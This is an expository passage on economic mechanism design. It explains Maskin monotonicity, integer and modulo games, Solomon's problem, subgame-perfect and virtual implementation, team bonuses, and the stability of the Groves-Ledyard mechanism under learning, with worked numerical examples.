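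Perhaps the players will settle on the truth because it is the obvious thing to say. Serrano mentions this "focal point" argument in favour of such mechanisms, but he also gives an example in which honesty is bad for everyone who has to be honest. Two players have identical payoffs:

| | Outcome *a* | Outcome *b* | Outcome *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| State 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The designer wants outcome *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2, and imposes *c* if the two players report different states. Each player gets 1 if both report honestly and 2 if both lie. A regulator would face this problem with two firms that both profit from the wrong decision.

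### What full implementation requires

A cleverer mechanism can sometimes remove the false equilibria. Whether one exists depends on how the desired outcome changes with the players' preferences. Write *L*ᵢ(*a*, *θ*) for the set of outcomes that player *i* likes no better than *a* in state *θ*. A social choice function *f* satisfies *Maskin monotonicity* if the following holds for every pair of states *θ* and *θ*′:

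if *f*(*θ*) = *a*, and *L*ᵢ(*a*, *θ*) is contained in *L*ᵢ(*a*, *θ*′) for every player *i*, then *f*(*θ*′) = *a*.

In words, if preferences change but the desired outcome *a* falls in nobody's ranking, *a* must stay the desired outcome. It falls in a player's ranking if the player used to like some other outcome no better than *a* but now prefers that outcome to *a*.

Every social choice function that a mechanism fully implements in Nash equilibrium has this property. To prove it, suppose *f*(*θ*) = *a*. The mechanism then has an equilibrium *m* in state *θ* that produces *a*. Since *m* is an equilibrium, every outcome that player *i* could reach by deviating alone lies in *L*ᵢ(*a*, *θ*). Now suppose the state changes to *θ*′ without *a* falling in anyone's ranking. The rules are the same, so each player can reach the same outcomes as before, and still prefers none of them to *a*. So *m*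 is also an equilibrium in *θ*′. Full implementation requires every equilibrium in *θ*′ to produce the desired outcome, so *f*(*θ*′) must be *a*.

The energy authority's goal passes the test. The authority wants oil in state 1, and oil drops from second in Alice's ranking in state 1 to last in state 2. The two-by-two table uses this drop. When Alice plays Top and Bob plays Left, they get oil, but Alice could get nuclear power by switching to Bottom. She ranks nuclear power last in state 1 and first in state 2, so (Top, Left) is an equilibrium only in state 1.

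Plurality voting does not meet this condition. In the earlier election with five voters, A and B had two votes each and A won on the tie-break. If the fifth voter, who ranked the candidates C, B, A, comes to prefer B to C, then B wins by three votes to two, even though A has not fallen in any voter's ranking. Maskin and Sjostrom report that other well-known voting rules also fail, including the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

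This limits what a designer gains by giving up dominant strategies. Serrano proves that if there are at least three outcomes and the players may have any strict ranking of them, a monotonic social choice function that always respects a unanimous first choice must be a dictatorship. He uses this result to derive the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which has the same conclusion. Nash equilibrium helps a designer who knows that only some rankings are possible, as the energy authority does. It also helps one who would accept any of several outcomes. Full implementation then means that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the acceptable ones. For example, the rule that accepts every outcome unless another is better for everybody is always monotonic. The rule that selects the results of competitive markets is also monotonic, as long as everyone ends up with some of every good.

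### King Solomon's problem

In the Bible, two women claim the same baby, and King Solomon has to give it to its mother. He can give it to Anne, give it to Bess, or have it cut in two. The women know who the mother is. The mother would rather her child go to the other woman than die, while the false claimant would rather it die than go to the mother.

| | Anne is the mother | Bess is the mother |
|---|---|---|
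| Anne's ranking | Anne's, Bess's, cut | Anne's, cut, Bess's |
| Bess's ranking | Bess's, cut, Anne's | Bess's, Anne's, cut |
| Solomon's goal | Anne's | Bess's |

Between the two columns, "Anne's" stays at the top of Anne's ranking and rises from last to second in Bess's. It has fallen in nobody's ranking, yet Solomon no longer wants it. His goal therefore isn't monotonic, so no mechanism fully implements it in Nash equilibrium.

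Suppose the rules have an equilibrium that gives the baby to Anne when she is the mother. That is the worst outcome for Bess, so she would change her message if doing so led to any other outcome. Therefore, given Anne's message, every message Bess could send must leave the baby with Anne. If Bess is the mother and both women send the same messages as before, Bess still can't change the outcome, and Anne has no reason to change her message because she gets the baby. Any such rules therefore also have an equilibrium that gives the baby to the wrong woman.

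Solomon found the mother, but Serrano argues that he cheated. In Serrano's reading, the king asked both women who the mother was, and said he would follow their answers if they agreed and cut the baby in two if they didn't. The true mother gave way and named the other woman, so their answers agreed and the false claimant should have received the baby under his rules. Solomon gave it to the mother instead. If the false claimant had foreseen this, she would probably have cried and given way too. Solomon could have kept to his rules by letting the women move in several stages or accepting a small chance of some other outcome.

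### Maskin's mechanism

Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, shows conversely that with three or more players, a mechanism can fully implement any goal that is monotonic and satisfies *no veto power*, which requires an outcome to be acceptable if all the players, or all but one, rank it first. No veto power holds when the players are dividing money or goods that they all want more of, because no two players will have the same favourite division. Maskin's 1977 version lacked a complete proof, and others supplied rigorous ones in the 1980s.

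The proof constructs one mechanism that works for every such goal. Each player announces a state, an outcome and a whole number, and the outcome follows from three rules:

- *Agreement.* If everybody announces the same state, the outcome that is right for that state, and the number 0, they get that outcome.
- *A single dissenter.* If all but one make such an announcement, the dissenter gets the outcome he or she proposes, but only if he or she would like it no better than the others' outcome *in the state the others announced*. Otherwise the others' outcome stands.
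- *The integer game.* In all other cases, the player with the highest number gets whatever outcome he or she proposed, and ties go to the player who comes first in a fixed order.

Adding a third consumer, Carol, to the energy example shows how the rules work. Carol ranks coal first and nuclear power last in both states, but she prefers oil to gas in state 1 and gas to oil in state 2. The authority still wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2.

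Suppose it is state 1 and everybody announces "state 1, oil, 0". Alice could get coal or nuclear power by deviating alone, Bob could get coal or gas, and Carol could get gas or nuclear power. Each of them prefers oil to both of their alternatives, so the truthful announcement is an equilibrium.

Now suppose everybody makes the same announcement in state 2. Alice can dissent and ask for nuclear power. The authority grants her request because in state 1 she would like nuclear power less than oil. But in state 2 it is her favourite, so she gains by dissenting and the lie is not an equilibrium. If the announcement were true, no dissenter could gain. Monotonicity guarantees that somebody can gain by dissenting whenever a lie would lead to the wrong outcome.

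The integer game covers the remaining combinations of messages. If the three consumers all announce different things, anyone who isn't getting their favourite source can get it by announcing a higher number, so an equilibrium is possible only if all three have the same favourite. If only one consumer dissents, either of the other two can also change messages, start the integer game and win it. An equilibrium then requires those two to share a favourite, which would be an acceptable outcome by no veto power. Alice, Bob and Carol have three different favourites in each state, so in every equilibrium they all agree and tell the truth.

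The argument needs three players because with only two, the designer can't tell from conflicting reports which player is the dissenter. The designer must then choose an outcome for every such conflict that gives neither player a reason to start it. This is usually possible when there are goods to withhold, and the original table includes such outcomes for Alice and Bob. But if two players may rank the outcomes in any strict order, Maskin and Sjostrom show that only a dictatorship can ensure that the players never end up with an outcome they both like less than some other.

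The theorem also depends on complete information. If players know only their own types, honesty must be an equilibrium, as in the revelation principle, and the goal must satisfy a condition called *Bayesian monotonicity*. This condition requires that, for any pattern of lies that changes the outcome, the designer can offer an alternative that some player would want if the others were lying, but that no type of that player would want if the others were honest. The third message in Whitmeyer's game provides such an alternative. Serrano warns that the condition is sometimes extremely restrictive.

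### The objection to integer games

Nobody would run an election or an energy board this way. Jackson's *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (1992) called devices like the integer game "tail-chasing", and John Moore criticized them in the same year. An ordinary mechanism removes a bad equilibrium by giving some player a better reply. In the integer game, a higher number can beat each better reply, so players who want different outcomes have no stable set of announcements. If Bob announces 6, Alice wants to announce 7, and then Carol wants to announce 8. This is enough for the proof, because the players are not in a bad equilibrium, but the theory then doesn't predict what they will do. Real players would have to stop somewhere, and the winner would get their own favourite outcome.

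The device also fails if the designer makes it finite by capping the numbers. Suppose the highest permitted number is 9 and ties go to Alice. In state 1, all three announce 9 and Alice asks for gas. Alice gets her favourite, and neither Bob nor Carol can announce a higher number. This is an equilibrium with gas, although the authority wants oil.

A common substitute is the *modulo game*. Each of the three consumers picks a number from 1 to 3, and the remainder when the sum is divided by 3 determines who chooses the outcome. Each player has a winning number whatever the others pick, so no fixed choice of numbers is stable unless all three want the same thing. But the players can randomize. Suppose the state is 1 and all three report it truthfully, but each asks for their own favourite outcome and picks a number at random. Nobody can improve on a one-third chance of winning, so this is an equilibrium.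 The consumers get gas, nuclear power or coal with equal probability, and never oil.

Maskin's theorem at first covered only equilibria in which players don't randomize. Maskin and Sjostrom show that his original mechanism can also have bad equilibria in which they do. A player who wants to dissent may not know what the others will announce, and the rules may allow a proposal against one announcement but not against another. Maskin fixed this by letting each player submit a list with a proposal for every announcement the others might agree on. The change eliminates these bad equilibria, but the mechanism still relies on an integer game with no upper limit.

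Serrano defends the integer game as a method of proof. Maskin's mechanism has to handle every monotonic goal at once, so it must be abstract, and a designer with a particular problem can look for something more natural. The objection to integer games doesn't affect the theory's negative results, because the proof that monotonicity is necessary doesn't use one. Solomon's problem therefore remains unsolvable in Nash equilibrium. For the positive results, Serrano's defence works only if more natural mechanisms can achieve the same goals.

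Jackson studied what a designer can achieve by assuming only that players avoid dominated strategies. If every mechanism is allowed, the designer can implement practically any goal. The mechanisms that make this possible use endless chains of messages, each dominated by the next, so that players avoid every message in the chain. Jackson then considered *bounded* mechanisms, in which every dominated strategy is dominated by some strategy that is not itself dominated. With these mechanisms, a designer who wants one particular outcome in each state can implement only strategy-proof goals. Implementing any other goal of this kind requires the endless chains.

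### Finite mechanisms

Results for Nash equilibrium have been better, although they took longer to establish. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden noted that, in general settings, economists had proved monotonicity sufficient only by using integer games or similar devices. The first mechanisms to avoid these devices relied on stronger assumptions about the players. *Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms* (Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava, 1994) assumes that players reach a Nash equilibrium and also avoid weakly dominated strategies. One of its mechanisms divides goods between two people, each of whom either describes both people's preferences or proposes a pair of divisions.

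Each of two people either describes both people's preferences or proposes two divisions. If both describe preferences, a person whose description of the other doesn't match the other's own gets nothing. What people say about themselves affects their own share only if the other person proposes divisions. They then get their part of whichever division better suits the preferences they stated. Honesty about oneself is therefore never worse than lying and sometimes better, and once both are honest about themselves, each has to be honest about the other or get nothing. But a person who proposes divisions always gets nothing, so nobody has a reason to do it. Maskin and Sjostrom call it disturbing that the only reason to be honest about oneself is the chance that the other person will act so plainly against their own interest. A mechanism that Sjostrom designed for three or more people avoids this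 problem.

*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) shows that if there are finitely many states and players can be fined, a finite mechanism can fully implement any monotonic social choice function, even with only two players. The result requires no assumption about dominated strategies, and the mechanism uses neither integer games nor modulo games. Each player reports the state twice. The first report includes a description of the player's own type, which can challenge other players' proposals, and the second report is a proposal. The mechanism randomly draws one player's description and one player's proposal. It normally chooses the right outcome for the proposed state. But if the description contradicts the proposal in a way that matters, the mechanism usually switches to an outcome that the challenger would prefer only if the proposal were false.

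In the energy example, suppose Alice and Bob both propose state 1 when the true state is 2. If Alice describes her type truthfully, she challenges Bob's proposal, and the mechanism can replace oil with nuclear power, which she would rank last if Bob were right. Bob also pays a fine more than twice what any change of outcome could be worth to him, so he does better to propose state 2. Alice pays a further fine if her description contradicts her own proposal and Bob has described her correctly. The mechanism gives players a reason to describe themselves honestly by settling a small share of challenges with lotteries in which a false description would get them a worse prize.

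This mechanism has finitely many messages, so players cannot outbid one another without end. In equilibrium nobody challenges anyone or pays a fine. Banerjee and colleagues prove this for a class of equilibria that includes every Nash equilibrium, whether or not players randomize, so the problem with the modulo game doesn't arise. Maskin's mechanism works without money, but this one requires players who value money at the same rate in every outcome and can afford the fines, and a designer who would really collect them.

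## Ways to exclude unwanted equilibria, and what they cost

No rules let King Solomon identify the mother in every Nash equilibrium, but he can do better if he can charge money for the baby. Glazer and Ma (1989), in *Efficient allocation of a "prize"*, proposed a procedure for a king who can name a price that only the mother would pay. Suppose the baby is worth 100 to the mother and 40 to the false claimant, and the price is 70. In the version Ponti (2000) describes in *Splitting the Baby in Two*, Anne speaks first and either yields the baby to Bess or claims it. If Anne claims it, Bess can accept or challenge. If Bess challenges, she buys the baby from Solomon for 70, and Anne pays a small fine, say 5.

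Working backward from the last move shows that the mother gets her child and nobody pays. If Anne is the mother, challenging her claim would make Bess pay 70 for a baby she values at 40. Bess would therefore accept the claim, and Anne, who foresees this, makes it. If Bess is the mother, she would gain 30 by challenging, so Anne yields to avoid the fine.

This reasoning picks out a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies that is an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, even those it never does. The procedure also has a Nash equilibrium in which the mother loses. Suppose Anne is the mother and Bess plans to challenge any claim. Anne then does best to yield, since a claim would cost her 5 and Bess would get the baby anyway. Bess loses nothing by this plan, because Anne yields and Bess never has to challenge. But the threat is empty, since Bess would lose 30 by challenging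 if Anne did claim. Subgame perfection rules out equilibria that depend on such threats.

Ponti changes the rules so that the threat no longer works. If both women claim the baby, a lottery decides which of them buys it for 70, and the other pays nothing. With an even chance of winning, the mother expects to gain 15 from a disputed claim and the false claimant expects to lose 15. The mother therefore claims the baby regardless of what she expects the other woman to do, and the bad Nash equilibrium disappears. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility result, because allowing payments changes the problem. With payments, Bess ranks "Anne gets the baby" below "Bess gets the baby and pays 70" if Bess is the mother, but above it if Anne is, so Solomon's goal has become monotonic.

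These procedures need a price between the two women's values, and they may fail when there are more claimants. *Distributing Awards Efficiently* (Bag and Sabourian, 2004) shows that Glazer and Ma's version then has equilibria in which the wrong person wins. *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma* (Mihara, 2011) removes the need for such a price by adding a small entry fee to a second-price auction and letting the women stay out. Each woman has to know only her own value and whether it is the higher one. The false claimant knows that the mother would outbid her, so she stays out to save the fee.

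### Adding stages for goals that are not monotonic

Moore and Repullo (1988) showed in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* that designers can achieve much more by ruling out empty threats. With at least three players and a divisible good that everyone wants, such as money, a mechanism with at most three stages can implement any social choice function in subgame-perfect equilibrium, even one that is not monotonic. Two players can be enough if the designer can destroy some of the good.

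Many reasonable goals aren't monotonic. In Moore and Repullo's example, each household values a bridge at 1, and the bridge costs less than the households together would be willing to pay. If one household's value rises to 100, building the bridge with the old contributions doesn't fall in anyone's ranking. Monotonicity therefore rules out charging that household more, although a planner might well want those who benefit most to pay most.

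Contracts raise the same difficulty. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, use an example by Oliver Hart and John Moore in which a good will turn out to be worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. The buyer and seller will both learn the value, but a court can't verify it. They want the buyer to pay exactly what the good is worth. This goal is not monotonic, because a sale at 10 falls in nobody's ranking when the value rises from 10 to 14. The following rules achieve it in subgame-perfect equilibrium:

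- The buyer announces "high" and pays 14, or announces "low" and pays 10 unless the seller challenges.
- After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6.
- If the buyer accepts this offer, the seller receives the 6 and also the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays a fine of 9 as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

The offer at 6 reveals the value. By then the buyer has already paid the fine, so only the rest matters:

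| Value of the good | Buyer's gain from buying at 6 | Buyer's gain from the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |

If the buyer lied, he will accept the offer and the seller will get 15 instead of 10, so she challenges lies. If he truthfully announced "low", he will refuse and she will have to pay 9, so she doesn't challenge a truthful announcement. The buyer therefore gets 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 from lying and 0 from honesty.

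Moore and Repullo concede that their general mechanisms are "far from simple". Players move simultaneously at each stage and choose from enormous sets of messages. The mechanisms were meant to show what is possible rather than to be realistic. For decisions about public goods, such as the bridge, they offer a simpler version in which players take turns and each player's preferences have to be known to only one other person.

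The fines cause a further problem in contracts. If the buyer refuses the offer at 6, the two parties have to pay 18 to an outsider, so both would be better off cancelling the contract and sharing the money. If they expect to do this, the fines don't deter them. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, point out that punishing both parties invites this kind of renegotiation.

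Banerjee and colleagues look instead at what players can prove. In their example, a government wants to allow, shrink or scrap a building project depending on whether the environmental threat is low, medium or high. The developer always wants to build, and an environmental group always wants to stop the project. Because these preferences are the same in every state, mechanisms like Maskin's or Moore and Repullo's cannot distinguish the states. But the developer may have research showing that the threat is not low. If the government can fine the players, it can fully implement any goal whose outcome differs between two states only when some player's evidence also differs. The mechanism asks each player to report the state and submit any evidence they have. It has one stage and works with two players.

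### What a slight doubt can do

The buyer and seller in the example know the value exactly, and each knows that the other knows it. Aghion and colleagues asked what happens if the two are only almost certain, by giving each player a signal that is nearly always right.

Suppose the two values are equally likely, the seller's signal is wrong about once in a hundred times, and the buyer's once in ten thousand. Suppose also that the buyer always reports his signal honestly and the seller expects him to. If her signal is high and he says "low", she concludes that her own signal is almost certainly the wrong one, so she doesn't challenge him. A buyer with a high signal can then say "low" and save 4, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues prove that with signals of this kind, making the errors rarer doesn't help, and there is still no equilibrium in which both players behave almost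 as they would under certainty.

A different pattern of errors creates an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. Here the signals hardly ever conflict, but when they do, the low one is nearly always right. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would be surprised and may conclude that her signal was low and that the good is therefore worth only 10, whatever his own signal was. He would then refuse the offer at 6. The seller foresees this and accepts 10 for a good that may well be worth 14. The buyer's threat to refuse is credible only because he has a tiny doubt about the good's value. If he knew for certain that it was worth 14, a challenge could not change his mind.

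The same problem affects every multi-stage mechanism with a goal that isn't monotonic, at least when there are finitely many states and messages. As in Maskin's proof that full implementation requires monotonicity, the strategies that produce the right outcome in one state are still a Nash equilibrium in another state, where that outcome is wrong. Subgame perfection rules out this bad equilibrium only because the equilibrium depends on empty threats, and Aghion and colleagues show that some arbitrarily small doubts make those threats credible. If the goal satisfies a slightly stronger form of monotonicity, a designer can often avoid the problem by using a one-stage mechanism that still works when players have small doubts.

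The theorem shows only that some small doubts do damage. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, a Bank of England working paper, argues that the 2016 paper's narrower class of doubts is more realistic, because people usually know their own preferences better than others do. This is a good reply to the second example, in which the seller's move convinces the buyer that the good is worth less to him than he thought, but a weaker reply to the first, where honesty breaks down even though the buyer is much better informed than the seller. Even certainty about the value may not ensure honesty, since Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, found many lies in the laboratory when both players knew the value.

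### A simpler two-stage scheme

Echenique and Núñez (2022), in *Price & Choose*, defend multi-stage mechanisms by giving up generality. Their mechanism is for two people who know each other's preferences, can pay each other, and want the option with the highest total value. The first person sets a price for each option, positive or negative, so that the prices add up to zero. The second person chooses an option and pays its price to the first.

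Suppose Alice sets prices for three energy sources and Bob chooses:

| | Gas | Oil | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Alice | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Value to Bob | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Price Bob pays Alice | −5 | 1 | 4 |

At these prices Bob is left with 5, the average of his three values, whichever source he chooses. If he strictly preferred one source, Alice could raise its price slightly and he would still choose it, so in equilibrium her prices must make him indifferent. Alice would be left with 4 from gas, 7 from oil and 4 from coal. If Bob did not choose oil, she could lower its price slightly and he would. They therefore get oil, which has the highest total value. Alice does better than Bob because she sets the prices, and Echenique and Núñez suggest letting the players bid for that role.

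The scheme uses no lotteries or fines, and no money leaves the pair. Echenique and Núñez also prove a version of their result in which players only approximately maximize their payoffs and one of them assumes the worst about the other's choice. They cite experiments in which subgame perfection predicted behaviour well in a related scheme, where one player draws up a shortlist and the other chooses from it.

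Price and Choose is simple, but it still has the problem that Aghion and colleagues identified. If coal became worth 6 to Bob instead of 9, buying oil for 1 would not fall in anyone's ranking, but the equilibrium price of oil would rise to 2. The payments are therefore not monotonic, and small doubts could allow other equilibria. The stronger argument for Price and Choose is that it is easy to understand.

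### Small fines and many small steps

A designer can avoid relying on credible threats by accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome. In *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, Abreu and Matsushima (1992) proved that this lets the designer implement any social choice function when there are three or more players and preferences meet very weak conditions. The mechanism is finite and gives the desired outcome with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. It works by *iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies*. Players rule out any strategy that is worse than some other strategy whatever the others do, then repeat the process with the strategies that remain.

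A game from the debate over this mechanism shows how the elimination works. Two players each choose red or blue. Each gets 480 if both choose red, 240 if both choose blue, and nothing if they choose differently. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but most people would expect the players to choose red. The designer in this example wants them both to choose blue.

The designer divides the game into 100 pieces. Each player submits a list of 100 colours, and the designer compares the two lists place by place. Each player receives 4.8 for every place where both lists have red and 2.4 for every place where both have blue. The player whose first red comes earlier pays a fine of 5, and both pay it if their first reds come in the same place.

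A player whose list starts with red is sure to pay the fine, because nobody can choose red earlier. Changing only that first colour to blue loses 4.8 but avoids the fine of 5 if the other player's list starts with red. If the other list starts with blue, the change gains 2.4 and can't make a fine more likely. Starting with blue is therefore always better. Once both players know that neither list will start with red, the same argument applies to the second place, then the third, and so on to the hundredth. Only a list of 100 blues survives, so each player gets 240 instead of 480 and nobody pays a fine.

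Abreu and Matsushima elicit the state by having the players describe their own preferences and then report the state many times. With a small probability, the mechanism ignores these reports and chooses a lottery for one player based on that player's description. A false description could only get the player a worse lottery, so players describe themselves honestly. Otherwise the mechanism picks one round of reports at random and follows the state that all the players, or all but one, named in that round. The first player to contradict the descriptions pays a fine. The designer sets the fine below the expected loss from a false description but above anything a player could gain by lying in a single round. Players therefore rule out false descriptions first, then lies in the first round, then lies in the second, and so on.

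In the colour game, the fine must be larger than 480 divided by the number of pieces, so it must exceed 48 with 10 pieces but only 0.48 with 1,000. However, smaller fines require a longer chain of reasoning, and players must trust each other to follow it to the end. Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, used the colour game to argue that players wouldn't do this. They suspected that players would choose red instead, since it is the obvious choice and pays both players twice as much.

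Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, replied that ordinary decision theory accepts this kind of step-by-step reasoning. The known paradoxes about common knowledge of rationality arise in games where players move in turn. In those games, a player may see another make a move that a rational player would never make, and must then decide what to believe about that player. This can't happen in Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism because everybody moves at once. They also said their "gut instinct" was that the mechanism would not do badly in practice.

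The reply shows that the argument is consistent, but Glazer and Rosenthal asked whether people would follow it. In Sefton and Yavaş's (1996) experiments, reported in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, people typically chose about three or four blues and then switched to red. Sefton and Yavaş point out that the colour game is an unusual test because the designer wants an outcome that is worse for both players.

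The small chance of a wrong outcome is also a drawback. Aghion and colleagues note that the designer must be willing to carry out an outcome everyone knows is very inefficient, which gives the players a reason to renegotiate even when they have all been honest. In a later paper, *Exact Implementation*, Abreu and Matsushima (1994) removed the chance of a wrong outcome with arbitrarily small fines, but their result requires players to eliminate *weakly* dominated strategies as well.

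### Unequal bonuses

An employer with two workers can make joint work the only equilibrium by paying them more, without needing a long chain of reasoning. Suppose working costs each of them 1. Their project succeeds for certain if both work, with probability 1/2 if one works, and with probability 1/4 if neither does. The employer sees only whether the project succeeds, so she offers each worker a bonus for success. With a bonus of 2, a worker's expected payoffs are:

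| | The other works | The other shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Shirk | 1 | 0.5 |

With a bonus of 2, a worker who expects the other to work is indifferent between working and shirking, so joint work is an equilibrium. A slightly larger bonus would make working strictly better. But joint shirking is also an equilibrium, because effort raises the chance of success by 1/2 if the other works but only by 1/4 if the other shirks. A worker who expects the other to shirk therefore needs a bonus of more than 4 to prefer working.

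The employer doesn't have to pay both of them that much. If one worker gets just over 4, that worker will work whatever the other does. The other, knowing this, will work for just over 2. The total is just over 6, compared with 4 if the employer trusts the workers to reach the good equilibrium, and just over 8 if she rules out the bad one while paying them equally. Eyal Winter showed in 2004 that when each person's effort makes the others' more productive, an employer who wants joint work to be the only equilibrium may have to pay workers differently even if they have the same ability and put in the same effort.

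The extra cost grows quickly with the size of the team. Suppose there are three workers, and the chance of success is 1 if all three work, 1/2 if two do, 1/4 if one does and 1/8 if none do. Bonuses of 2 each, or 6 in total, make joint work an equilibrium. To make it the only equilibrium, the employer needs bonuses of just over 8, 4 and 2, or just over 14 in total. If instead each extra worker added less to the chance of success than the one before, a bonus large enough to keep the last worker working would be more than enough for the others, and the employer wouldn't have to pay extra.

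Ilya Segal studied similar "divide and conquer" offers in a broader class of contracts. Suppose joining a new communications network costs each of three people 3, and each member gains 2 for every other member. If all three join, each gains 1, so the organiser could charge each almost 1. But they might also all stay out. To rule that out, the organiser can pay the first person just over 3, which makes joining worthwhile whatever the others do, and the second just over 1. The third then gains 1 from joining the other two, so the organiser can charge that person almost 1. In total, the organiser spends just over 3 instead of earning almost 3.

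The employer pays extra because she can't see who worked. If she could, she could pay each worker just over 1 for working and nothing for shirking, and both would work whatever they expected of each other. Novikov reports that in the Moscow school's incentive problems, arbitrarily small bonuses are enough to guarantee the planner's result in every equilibrium, even with several workers.

### Promises that may never have to be kept

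Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied an outsider who can see what each player does and credibly promise payments, but can't change the rules or impose fines. They called their approach *k-implementation*, where *k* is the most the outsider may have to pay if the players avoid dominated strategies.

Suppose such an outsider wants both players to choose blue in the original colour game, without the 100 pieces. The outsider promises 481 to anyone who chooses blue while the other chooses red. One player's payoffs are then:

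| | The other chooses red | The other chooses blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 480 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 + 481 = 481 | 240 |

Blue is now better whatever the other player does. Both choose blue and get 240 each, and the outsider pays nothing, because the promise applies only if the players choose different colours. Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism needed 100 rounds of elimination to get the same result with a fine of 5. This promise needs only one round, but the players must believe that the outsider would pay 481. Deposit insurance works similarly. Savers who trust the insurer have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, so the insurer doesn't have to compensate them for a bank run.

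Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that an outsider can do this at no cost for any Nash equilibrium in which players don't randomize, provided the outsider can promise large enough payments. For any other combination of choices, the cost is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. Suppose the outsider wants the first player to choose red and the second to choose blue, which pays them nothing in the original game. The first could gain 240 by switching to blue and the second 480 by switching to red, so the outsider would have to pay 720.

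The calculation assumes the players make no mistakes. If the outsider wants both to choose blue and one chooses red by accident, the outsider owes the other player 481.

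## Whether players who learn will reach the equilibrium

The promise of 481 for choosing blue works immediately only if the players compare the payoffs correctly before they choose. People who face unfamiliar rules often try something, see what the others do and adjust. If each adjustment takes them further from the equilibrium, it doesn't help the designer that the equilibrium is unique and gives the right outcome.

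Suppose two players each name a number, positive or negative. The designer pays a player who names *x* when the other names *y* the amount 10*x* − *x*²/2 − *sxy*, where *s* is a number the designer picks. The best reply to *y* is then 10 − *sy*, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 10/(1 + *s*). Now let both players start at 5 and always make the best reply to the other's last number:

| Round | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1.5 |
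|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 6.88 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 6.56 | 9.06 |
| 6 | 6.72 | −3.59 |
| Equilibrium | 6.67 | 4 |

Each round reverses the sign of the players' error and multiplies its size by *s*. With *s* = 0.5, the error halves each round. With *s* = 1.5, it grows by 50% each round, even though the players started only 1 away from the equilibrium.

### The Groves-Ledyard mechanism

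In 1977 Groves and John Ledyard proposed a mechanism for paying for public goods such as street lighting, which people can enjoy whether or not they contribute. Each of *n* people names an amount *x*ᵢ to add to the total, or to subtract from it, and the group buys the sum *X* at a cost of *q* per unit. Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, write person *i*'s payment as

*qX*/*n* + (*γ*/2) [ ((*n* − 1)/*n*) (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)² − *σ*ᵢ² ],

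where *μ*ᵢ is the average of the other people's numbers and *σ*ᵢ² is their variance. The first term is an equal share of the cost. The second is a penalty for differing from the others, and the third is a rebate that person *i* cannot influence. The designer chooses *γ*, the *punishment parameter*.

Suppose the good costs 5 per unit, *γ* is 10, and four people name 1 while a fifth names 2. The group buys 6 units for 30. The fifth person pays an equal share of the cost, which is 6, plus a penalty of 4. Each of the others pays 6 minus a net rebate of 1. The payments add up to 30 here, and they always cover the cost exactly, even when nobody plays an equilibrium strategy.

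In equilibrium, each person chooses *x*ᵢ so that one more unit is worth to them exactly what it adds to their payment, which is *q*/*n* + *γ*((*n* − 1)/*n*)(*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ). The differences *x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ sum to zero across the group, so these additions sum to *q*, the cost of a unit. The group as a whole therefore values the last unit at exactly its cost, which is the condition for buying the right amount.

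This holds for every positive *γ*, but *γ* also determines how strongly people react to each other. With *γ* near zero, a person who sees the four others each ask for one unit too many will cut his or her own request by almost 4. If all five react this way, an error of 1 each turns into an error of almost −4, and then of almost 16. Healy and Mathevet, in *Designing Stable Mechanisms for Economic Environments*, calculate how the reaction changes with *γ* in five-person groups like those in the experiments. For people whose value for an extra unit falls by 16 with each unit bought, the steepest fall in those groups, the formula gives:

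| *γ* | Change in a person's best reply when the other four each add 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | −3.8 |
| 10 | −2.3 |
| 30 | −1 |
| 80 | 0 |
| 260 | +0.6 |

Errors therefore shrink once *γ* exceeds 30. In Chen and Plott's laboratory experiments, people chose their equilibrium messages much more often when *γ* was 100 than when it was 1.

Larger groups need a larger *γ*. With 100 people of the same kind, the threshold rises from 30 to about 790. Muench and Walker (1983) showed that as the group grows, the mechanism becomes highly unstable if *γ* stays small. They also found that if *γ* grows, payoffs can become so flat that people have little reason to look for the best message. Page and Tassier (2007) found that a large *γ* can also remove inefficient equilibria at the limits of what people may ask for, where learners could otherwise get stuck.

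The mechanism can also leave people worse off than if they had stayed out. Hurwicz and Mark Walker designed alternatives that avoid this by producing *Lindahl allocations*, in which each person pays a personal price per unit and, at those prices, everybody wants the same total. But these mechanisms were unstable too. Kim, building on James Jordan's work from 1986, showed that for a certain class of preferences, every mechanism that yields Lindahl allocations in Nash equilibrium is unstable for at least one combination of preferences in the class. Designers who want stability must therefore restrict the preferences they allow for, usually by assuming that preferences are *quasilinear*, meaning that people value money at the same rate however much they have.

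### Why no way of learning works in every game

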